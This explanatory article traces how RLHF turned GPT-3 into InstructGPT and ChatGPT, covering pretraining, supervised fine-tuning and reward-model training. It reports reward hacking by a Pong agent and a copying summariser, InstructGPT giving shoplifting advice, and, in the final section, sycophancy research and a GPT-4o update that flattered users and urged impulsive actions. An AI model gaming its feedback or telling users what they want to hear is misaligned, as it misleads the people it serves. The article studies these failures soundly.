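# How reinforcement learning from human feedback turned a pretrained language model into a dialogue agent

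## What a pretrained language model does before any feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher. OpenAI made it well known in 2022 with InstructGPT, which trained GPT-3, a language model that could only continue text, to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on them. Contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their preferences. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI used nearly the same method to train ChatGPT later that year.

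Training GPT-3 with human feedback cost a small fraction of what GPT-3 itself had cost. This makes sense because GPT-3 could already write fluent stories and answer many questions, though it often did neither when simply asked.

### Predicting the next token

GPT-3 is a pretrained model, or base model, which means that its only training task was to predict the next token of existing text. A token is a word or part of a word. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_0, \dots, x_{n-1}$, training lowers this loss:

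$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \log p_\theta(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the training text is "The frog jumped into the pond", and the model gives "pond" a probability of 0.05. The loss at that position is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. It would be about 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and zero at a probability of 1. A training step shifts the weights slightly to make "pond" more likely after words like these.

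Even a very good predictor's loss stays well above zero, because most next words are hard to guess. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank, an old collection of news text. This means GPT-3 gave the right word a probability of about one in twenty, on a geometric average. The previous best for a model not trained on that collection was 35.8.

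GPT-3 computes its probabilities with a transformer, a type of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3) that also encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step compares every position with the earlier ones and mixes in information from them, giving some more weight than others. At the last "the" in the frog sentence, the network can draw on "frog" and "jumped". A mask blocks later positions, since otherwise the network could copy the token it is supposed to predict. Each layer then uses a small feed-forward network to transform each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary,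 and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

To write, the program picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. The loop treats the user's words and the model's words alike, as parts of the text so far.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers and can take in 2,048 tokens at once. Brown and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the mix came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They cut this archive from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, partly by keeping pages that resembled high-quality reference texts. A second web collection made up 22% of the mix, two sets of books 16%, and English Wikipedia 3%. Training went through Wikipedia more than three times but through less than half of the Common Crawl text. None of the cleaning steps selected for requests followed by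 good answers, which appear on the web alongside everything else that people write after a question.

(Many developers now add a later stage to pretraining on a smaller and typically more specialised body of text, which *Position* (2025) calls mid-training. A base model from 2026 may therefore have had rather more preparation than GPT-3 did.)

### Two requests that GPT-3 did not carry out

Ouyang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3 was asked, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. It responded with three more story requests in French, none of which mentioned a frog. They asked for stories about a child who wants to know everything about the games of the gods, a young man's adventure in a distant age, and a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. Given the same prompt, InstructGPT began a story about a lost and exhausted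 frog looking for a time machine.

The researchers' other example is a question about the purpose of the list C in a short Python function that computes binomial coefficients. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, each saying that C stores the value of one of its own entries, but did not pick one. InstructGPT answered that the list stores values of the binomial coefficient as the function runs, which the researchers call not quite correct.

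These examples are only illustrations. The researchers chose the prompts to show the contrast, although they did not choose among the outputs. They also note that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time.

Both of GPT-3's outputs are good predictions of what might come next. A one-line request for a story about a time-travelling frog looks like an item from a teacher's list of writing exercises, which would be followed by another exercise. A question about the purpose of a variable looks like an exam question, which often has answer options under it. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) observes that a base model has to model the many kinds of speakers who produced its training text in order to predict it. A helpful expert replying to a stranger is only one of them. The half-and-half result on the code question fits this reading, since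 the prompt could come from an exam or a forum, and each run continues it as one or the other. Ouyang and colleagues call the next-token objective "misaligned" because predicting a web page is a different goal from following the user's instructions helpfully and safely, and GPT-3 had trained only on prediction.

If a prompt looks like the wrong kind of document, the user can rewrite it to look like the right kind. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the simplest version, which is to open with "This is a 1000 word essay on..." instead of asking for the essay. GPT-3's customers became good at writing such prompts. One schematic prompt in the appendix to Ouyang and colleagues gets a simple summary by telling a story in which a second grader asks what a passage means. The passage follows, and the prompt breaks off just after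 the child's parent announces a rewording in plain terms, so the most likely continuation is the summary.

A few-shot prompt does the same job by placing several solved examples of a task before the new case, without changing the model's weights. Brown and colleagues explain why this helps on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that the missing word must end it, so a base model also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. Several fill-in-the-blank examples raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%. On WebQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions, examples raised accuracy from 14.4% to 41.5%. The examples did not contain the answers to the test questions, so GPT-3 must already have been able to produce many of those answers. Brown and colleagues suspect that the style of the questions or answers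 was unlike its training text. The gain on TriviaQA, another quiz set, was much smaller, from 64.3% to 71.2%.

Adding examples to the prompt only partly fixes the problem, and it can make results worse. GPT-3 did slightly worse on LAMBADA with one example than with none, and the full set of examples cut the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%. Examples also take up room in the prompt, and somebody has to write them. Two members of the InstructGPT team each spent an hour looking for the best general-purpose prefix to make GPT-3 follow instructions. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the prefixed model 71% of the time.

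### Policy, reward, episode and KL divergence

Feedback training uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a score and adjusts. The policy is the part of the system that acts, and training changes it. The reward is the score, and an episode is one round of acting and scoring.

A language model already fits this scheme. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treats the model $\rho$ as a policy. Given a prompt $x$, the policy is the set of probabilities $\rho(y \mid x)$ of the possible continuations $y$, and the action is the answer. In InstructGPT's training, an episode consisted of one customer prompt, one answer from the model and one score. No user replied, so conversation came into the training only through prompts that already contained several turns.

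One more quantity comes up at almost every later step. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and in RLHF it tracks how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\rho$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

If we simplify the earlier code question to two outcomes, explaining the list and writing exam options, GPT-3 produces each about half the time. A policy that explains the list 90% of the time has a KL divergence from GPT-3 of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). A policy that always explains it has a divergence of 0.69 nats. If GPT-3 had explained the list only once in a million attempts, a policy that always did so would have a divergence of at least 13.8 nats. So what users see can change a lot with only a small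 change in the distribution, provided the base model already produces the desired behaviour fairly often.

### A claim to test

That arithmetic suggests an explanation for why a little feedback had such a large effect. The model gains knowledge by predicting a huge body of text, and a large transformer has the capacity to hold that knowledge and apply it to a prompt. Feedback then selects the behaviour people want from everything the model might write.

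The GPT-3 results broadly fit the idea that feedback selects behaviour the pretrained model already has. Before any feedback, the model gave the right kind of reply to the code question half the time. Capacity seems to matter too, because Brown and colleagues trained models of eight sizes on the same number of tokens, and the larger ones made better use of examples in the prompt and answered more trivia questions. But selection is hard to separate from teaching. Raising the frequency of a behaviour from 50% to 95% is plainly selection, while producing an answer that the base model would almost never have written looks more like teaching. KL divergence measures both on the same scale, with no threshold between them. Few-shot prompting has a similar ambiguity, and Brown and colleagues don't assume either that the model learns a new task from the examples or that it recognises one from training.

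The account can be tested. If feedback only selects from what the base model can already do, a good enough prompt, or enough attempts, should get the base model to do most of what the trained model does. If RLHF reliably produces correct answers that no prompt and no amount of sampling can get from the base model, the account is wrong about feedback. Its claim about capacity would also be in doubt if a small model with feedback knew as much as a large one. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, but that doesn't show the smaller model knew as much, because people can prefer a model that does as they ask to one that knows more.

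### From simulated robots to written instructions

RLHF was used on simulated robots and Atari games before it was used on language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it or write a formula for it. A person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A network learned to predict those choices, and the policy was trained to behave in ways the network predicted people would prefer. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips.

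OpenAI later ran this same loop on GPT-3, but we can learn little from it here about the three ingredients, because it involved no pretraining. The robot's policy started from random weights. People supplied the goal, and the policy learned the skill by practicing in a simulator, where it is easy to run many trials. The experiments also revealed a problem that the method still has. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

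Ziegler and colleagues brought pretraining into reinforcement learning from human feedback by starting from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. They asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a passage from a book, judging either how happy or how vividly descriptive each one was. After training on 5,000 of these choices, the model beat the original 86% of the time, and using 20,000 choices did not improve the result. This roughly fits the idea that feedback selects among behaviors the pretrained model already has, since a model trained on books has already learned many styles.

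Training worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 labels, the model had become what the researchers call a "smart copier", lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people, but the researchers did not. They suspected that labellers were checking for copying because it was a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. The model copied because training had faithfully followed feedback that measured the wrong thing.

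In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to the same Reddit task with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and put much of their effort into the labelling. They sent out comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and checked their choices until the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. They also began reinforcement learning from a model already trained on human-written summaries. This time, people preferred outputs that actually summarized the posts.

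InstructGPT used nearly the same procedure for a different task. Instead of Reddit posts, the prompts were whatever customers typed into OpenAI's service, including requests for stories, lists of ideas, rewrites, and answers to questions. Customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so there were few to train on at first, and contractors had to write the first requests as well as the first answers.

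## Writing demonstrations and the first fine-tuning

InstructGPT's training began with demonstrations, each of which is a prompt paired with an answer that a person wrote for it.

### Where the prompts came from

The contractors, or labellers, wrote the first prompts in three ways. For some, they made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For others, they wrote an instruction with several worked examples, such as a request to give a tweet's sentiment, followed by tweets and their sentiments. For the rest, they wrote prompts based on what applicants on OpenAI's waiting list had said they wanted GPT-3 for. One labeller first rewrote the applicants' descriptions as vague tasks that no longer identified anyone.

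When an instruction came with $K$ solved cases, Ouyang and colleagues built $K$ training examples from it. In each example, the model had to answer one case, with the other $K-1$ given in the prompt. The final count of about 13,000 prompts therefore includes variations on the same instruction.

OpenAI fine-tuned a first model on this material and released it as a beta in early 2021. Customers could use it in the Playground, a web page for typing prompts into a model. Because the model followed instructions, customers began to send it instructions, which OpenAI used as training prompts for later models. Whenever someone switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI showed a notice that it might train on their prompts. The researchers did not use prompts from customers' finished products, where consent would have been harder to get.

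They discarded prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, since a customer may send one template many times with small changes. They kept no more than about 200 prompts from any one user and removed personal information from the training prompts. They also put all of a user's prompts into the same set, whether training, validation or test. A random split would have made the test too easy, because the model might have trained on near-copies of the test prompts from the same customer.

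Labellers sorted the prompts in the larger collection that OpenAI later used for the reward model by type. Requests for new text, such as an advertisement or a short story, made up 45.6% of them. Open questions made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2% and chat only 8.4%.

However, labellers had still written most of the prompts that the demonstrations answered, 11,295 of the 12,725 in the training set. Customers sent the other 1,430. The labellers' prompts averaged 437 tokens, but the median answer was only 18, as one would expect if many of these prompts listed solved cases and then asked for a one-word label. Customers' prompts averaged 153 tokens, with a median answer of 39.

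### The people who wrote the answers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model answers, and the researchers checked how well these judgements matched their own. Candidates also answered a few sensitive prompts, and the researchers graded the answers out of 7. The soft cut-offs were 75% agreement and a grade of 6. Candidates were also asked for which topics or cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used their responses to choose a team that covered many areas.

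Nineteen of the labellers later answered an anonymous survey. About three-quarters of them were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%.

The labellers had to work out what the user wanted, even when the prompt only implied it, and skip prompts that were too unclear. During training, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but it reversed that order for the final evaluations. One of the researchers' examples shows the effect of the training rule. Given a question about how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 continued with similar questions, including one about getting away with murder, while InstructGPT gave a paragraph of shoplifting advice. The researchers were considering training the model to refuse such requests, but worried that it would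 then refuse innocent ones too.

Some of the demonstrations are public. One prompt asks for a shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini, and the labeller wrote only a list of nine ingredients. GPT-3 continued the recipe with a baking time. The fully trained InstructGPT gave the baking time and then the ingredients, with mostly invented quantities. Another prompt asks for one good and one bad trend from a news report on employment. The labeller wrote that jobless claims had risen from 860,000, although the figure in the report was 866,000. So the demonstrations were short and on task, but not always accurate.

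### Training on the answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) carries on with next-token training, now on the demonstrations. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gives this loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y)}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the written answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. This is nearly the pretraining loss, except that the sum covers only the answer. The model takes in the prompt but isn't trained to predict it. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a Tamil language model, explains that the model should learn to write replies, not to predict what users say. InstructGPT's labeller-written examples averaged 437 tokens of prompt and 38 of answer, so more than nine-tenths of the terms in a loss over the whole text would have come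 from the prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. The largest model took eight examples per update, for a total of about 25,000 updates. They tried five learning rates (the size of each adjustment) for this model and seven for each of the smaller ones. They also used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step to discourage memorising.

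The model still memorised the demonstrations it was trained on, and after one epoch its loss on held-out demonstrations began to get worse. Researchers would normally stop training there, but labellers' ratings of the model's answers kept improving with more epochs, so the team trained it for 16.

These results can both be true because the loss depends on the probability the model gives to the labeller's exact words, even though a request for a story has many good answers. Suppose an answer could begin with either of two good words, and labellers use each half the time. After one epoch, the model gives each word a probability of 0.4 and leaves 0.2 for everything else, including all the bad openings. After sixteen epochs, it gives one word 0.9, the other 0.05, and everything else 0.05. The average loss has risen from 0.92 to 1.55, but the maximum chance of a bad opening has fallen from 20%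 to 5%.

This is probably at least part of what happened, since the SFT model became more one-sided. On a test in which the model chooses between sentences that differ only in a pronoun, an even split scores 1 bit of entropy. The full-size GPT-3 averaged 0.74 bits and the SFT model 0.50.

Validation loss was a poor guide to labellers' preferences, so the researchers chose their final SFT model by its score from the reward model, which they had found to predict those preferences better. The recipe's first two steps therefore overlapped, since choosing the model from the first step required a reward model trained on rankings, which is nominally the second step.

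Reinforcement learning did not start from that winner, however. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 separately to make a starting point:

| | SFT model used for comparison | Starting point for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the demonstrations | 16 | 2 |
| Pretraining text mixed in | None | 10% |
| Peak learning rate, largest model | 5.03 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.45 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Basis for choosing | Reward-model score | Low loss on held-out demonstrations and pretraining text |

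They had tried one and two epochs, with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining text. Only the 10% mix stood out after reinforcement learning, and the other choices made little difference.

When Ouyang and colleagues compare InstructGPT with "SFT", they mean the model fine-tuned for 16 epochs, but reinforcement learning started from one fine-tuned for only two. Labellers' ratings rose with more epochs, so the comparison probably understates how much reinforcement learning improved on its starting point.

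### From instructions to conversation

InstructGPT could already hold a kind of conversation if the user wrote the prompt as a transcript. A typical chat prompt described a friendly AI assistant, gave a few lines labelled alternately "Human" and "AI", and ended after the last "AI" label for the model to complete the line. Users made up their own labels, such as "Me" and "Buddha" in one example. This format is fragile because only the labels separate the speakers, so a base model may finish its own line and go on to write the human's next one.

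A chat template fixes the convention. Before the model receives a conversation, a program wraps each message in markers, usually special tokens that a user cannot produce by typing. One marker opens a turn and names the role, typically system, user or assistant. (The system message holds the developer's general instructions, such as a persona.) Another marker closes the turn. Developers format their training conversations with the same template and include the closing marker in the answer, so the model learns to produce it. When it does, the program stops generating text and waits for the user.

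Templates have since gained other uses. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a template that puts the results of tools such as web search in a separate "environment" role. The template in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on a model from the chip company NVIDIA, removes the model's earlier reasoning from the text whenever the user sends a new message.

Anthropic was working on dialogue before ChatGPT came out. In 2021, Askell and colleagues proposed a general language assistant as a testbed for alignment research. They wanted it to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the InstructGPT team adapted these three criteria. One of the Askell group's assistants was a base model with a long prompt of sample conversations placed before the user's message. In 2022, Bai and colleagues collected human feedback within conversations by having workers chat with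 an assistant and choose between two replies at each turn.

For ChatGPT, released in November 2022, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant (OpenAI, 2022). They could consult model-written suggestions as they composed the assistant's replies, so the demonstrations were not entirely human work. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data to the same dialogue format and mixed it with the new conversations. The rest of the method was nearly the same as InstructGPT's, so much of what made ChatGPT feel like a conversation partner probably came from the form of its examples.

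### Demonstrations written by models

Models now write most demonstrations in the open recipes, and the datasets are much larger. Lambert puts the instruction data at roughly 10,000 examples for InstructGPT and a million for Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024. The set for Olmo 3's Instruct model has about 2.15 million prompts. People still supply many of the requests, including about 302,000 from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats. The Olmo team replaced collected answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 with answers from GPT-4.1. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote much of the reasoning for the version that reasons at length before answering. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, an account from the team, calls this distillation, the usual term for training one model on another's outputs.

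Filtering has partly replaced the work that labellers did in 2021. The Olmo team ran generated code against tests and used programs to check whether answers obeyed constraints in the prompt. They removed incomplete reasoning, heavy repetition and requests the model could not fulfil, such as requests for images. They also removed answers that mentioned other developers, since Olmo might otherwise have learned to introduce itself as another company's model. They trained the reasoning models for two epochs and chose among candidates first by benchmark scores, then by their own impressions of the answers to a set of questions.

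NVIDIA has automated even the writing of multi-turn conversations. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), GLM-5, an open model, writes several replies to a real user's opening message, and a reward model picks the best. GLM-5 then plays the user, following hand-written strategies such as asking for clarification or challenging an assumption. Some conversations keep weaker replies in the earlier turns. NVIDIA trains only on the final reply, so the model is trained to recover from a poor start. Its October 2026 models, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), still begin post-training with SFT before any reinforcement learning.

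This change makes it harder to say that fine-tuning only selects among abilities the base model already has. Two million answers from stronger models can teach a lot of new knowledge, which thirteen thousand mostly brief answers could not. The Olmo team describes SFT on reasoning examples as an efficient way for small models to acquire reasoning ability.

Their tests of the data mix still show something like selection. On the earlier OLMo 2, they started from a mix of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 of one kind at a time. Adding WildChat raised the score on AlpacaEval, which rates chat answers, from 5.8 to 19.2, but raised the score on a broad knowledge test only from 50.0 to 51.9. Adding examples of precise instruction-following raised the score on a test of that skill from 61.7 to 74.1, but cut a coding score from 23.2 to 14.6. The added examples probably changed how the model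 responded to programming questions, since 100,000 examples are unlikely to have erased a third of what it knew about programming.

Imitation also eventually stopped helping. The Olmo team made their fine-tuned reasoning model worse by training it further on answers from Qwen3 32B, another strong open model. The same kind of answers helped once the team paired each with a poorer one and trained the model to prefer the better one.

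## Comparing answers and training the reward model

In the second step of InstructGPT's training, labellers ranked the model's answers instead of writing their own, and the reward model learned to give higher scores to the answers they had ranked higher.

### Why labellers ranked the answers

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to score answers on an absolute scale and found that they struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. One person may give a 5 to an answer that another would give a 6, and someone who has just read ten poor answers may score the eleventh generously. These differences matter much less when a person compares answers side by side. A comparison doesn't show how much better the preferred answer was, but in tests on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores.

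InstructGPT's labellers also rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Then they ranked the answers, and OpenAI encouraged them to mark ties. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on the rankings and dropped the tied pairs. In Stiennon and colleagues' earlier summarisation project, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss.

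The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts. This time, customers had written 80% of them. Most of the answers came from SFT models, and some from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

### From one ranking to many pairs

Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. Ranking the answers together saves labour because the labeller has to read and understand the prompt only once.

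At first, the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model memorised its training data in a single pass. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs, so after shuffling, the network could train on the same text eight times. The pairs also contain heavily overlapping information, since a labeller who ranks an answer first makes one judgement that produces eight winning pairs.

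The researchers fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch. The network scores each of the nine answers once, then the program computes the 36 differences between pairs of scores and updates the weights once. This takes nine runs of the network instead of 36, and accuracy on held-out comparisons improved greatly. Each batch held 64 prompts, or up to 2,304 pairs. The researchers still trained for only one epoch, because further epochs quickly made the model worse on new data.

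### The loss, worked through

For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the reward model $r_\theta$ gives each answer a score, and training lowers this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the scores into the probability that a labeller prefers the first answer. Without the fraction in front, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

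Suppose the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted preference is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. Other gaps give these values:

| Score gap (preferred minus rejected) | Predicted chance of the labeller's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |

The push on the gap equals the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller did not make. At a gap of 1, a labeller who picks the higher-scored answer widens the gap with a push of 0.27, and one who picks the other answer narrows it with a push of 0.73. If 73% of labellers pick the higher-scored answer, the pushes balance and the gap stays at 1. People disagree more often when two answers are close in quality, so the reward model can learn how much better one answer is from many choices that only indicate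 which is better.

This works only if one scale can describe everyone's preferences. If half the labellers strongly prefer short answers and the other half strongly prefer long ones, the gap between their rewards settles at zero, as it would if nobody had a preference.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

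### One reward model for every policy

To make the reward model, the researchers replaced the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number. They used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable. This mattered because the researchers also used the reward model's weights to initialize the value function, a network that PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, needs to estimate expected reward. Running two more networks of GPT-3's size would also have required far more computing. In preliminary experiments, policies trained with the 6-billion-parameter reward model were just as strong. Using the same reward model throughout also made it easier to compare policies of different sizes.

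A reward model can usefully grade a language model nearly thirty times its size because it only has to recognise the better of two answers, which is often easier than writing one. A larger reward model still judges better. On summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1.

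### How good the signal was

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. OpenAI also hired a second set of labellers, who took no screening test and produced no training data. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they hadn't been trained on. They split the training labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out labellers, compared with 72.4% for the labellers the models had been trained on.

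Disagreement between labellers limits how accurate any reward model can be, although the limit may be higher than 73%. Suppose labellers always agree on 45% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. Two labellers then agree about 73% of the time, and the best possible predictor is also right about 73% of the time. Now suppose every pair is equally hard, and each labeller picks the more popular answer with a probability of 84%. Two labellers still agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), but a predictor that always picks the more popular answer is right 84% of the time. The real limit is probably between these two figures. If the agreement and accuracy figures come from similar pairs, the reward model's accuracy was somewhere between just below the limit and about eleven points below it.

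The drop of 2.8 points for the held-out group is small, so the reward model had mostly learned tastes that the labellers shared. But all five groups came from one team, which OpenAI had chosen partly for agreeing with its researchers, so the result gives little idea of how well the scores would match other people's preferences. To save money, OpenAI also had most comparisons labelled only once, so it often could not tell whether labellers would disagree about an answer or one of them had made a careless mistake.

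Accuracy also only measures whether the reward model puts two answers in the right order, while reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies.

Some of the disagreement comes more from the difficulty of the comparison than from differences in taste. In the summarisation project, agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs, but on about 95% of pairs they had discussed. Taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected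 one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs. They also tried leaving out low-confidence labels and the labellers who agreed least with others, but neither helped.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied the same summaries more closely. On one pair, about a road trip across the United States, 22 people split 11 to 11, while on another, about dating a married man, all 22 chose the same summary. The researchers trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons with different levels of agreement. The low-agreement set gave by far the worst accuracy, but a set with a range of agreement gave better accuracy than the set where people agreed most, and the best overall. They suspect that a reward model learns only superficial differences from one-sided pairs. If so, a developer who aims only for high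 agreement may get a worse reward model.

### Faults that the judges share

Random disagreement among judges tends to average out over tens of thousands of prompts, but the reward model learns the mistakes that most judges make.

Bias towards length is the best-documented case. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred the edit. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model favoured it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people, so the bias was stronger in the model. One likely reason is that longer summaries often cover more, which makes length an easy cue for a network to rely on. The reward model was quite sensitive to meaning in other ways.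 When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

OpenAI's instructions to labellers may have taught InstructGPT to hedge. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict this accurately, listed factors such as the cannonball's density, and mentioned the pumpkin being obliterated as only one possible outcome. Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect, but did not test, that labellers therefore favoured answers that hedged.

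The copying in Ziegler and colleagues' summaries also came partly from the instructions, which told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually true. The researchers found that 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But accuracy doesn't explain why labellers preferred the copied summaries even to human-written ones, 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. They preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's selection.

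### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used these features to predict which answer people preferred. Its predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and being truthful also raised that chance.

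The researchers then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. They took 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. A sycophantic answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. A bare correction is also a fairly unhelpful answer. Crowd workers, who could not look up the facts, mostly preferred the explained corrections too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

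A larger analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that human feedback is less to blame. It separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three sets of human choices. In Anthropic's data, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries. The gap was often large where the user was right and agreement was therefore warranted.

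A more troubling exception is that the gap in Chatbot Arena rose to 23.4 points when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, while in Community Alignment it was slightly negative. So the fault depends a lot on who judges and what they are asked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even sound choices can mislead a reward model. If most users in the data are right, answers that agree with them usually win, and the model may learn to reward agreement in general.

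OpenAI ran into this problem with a widely used product. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

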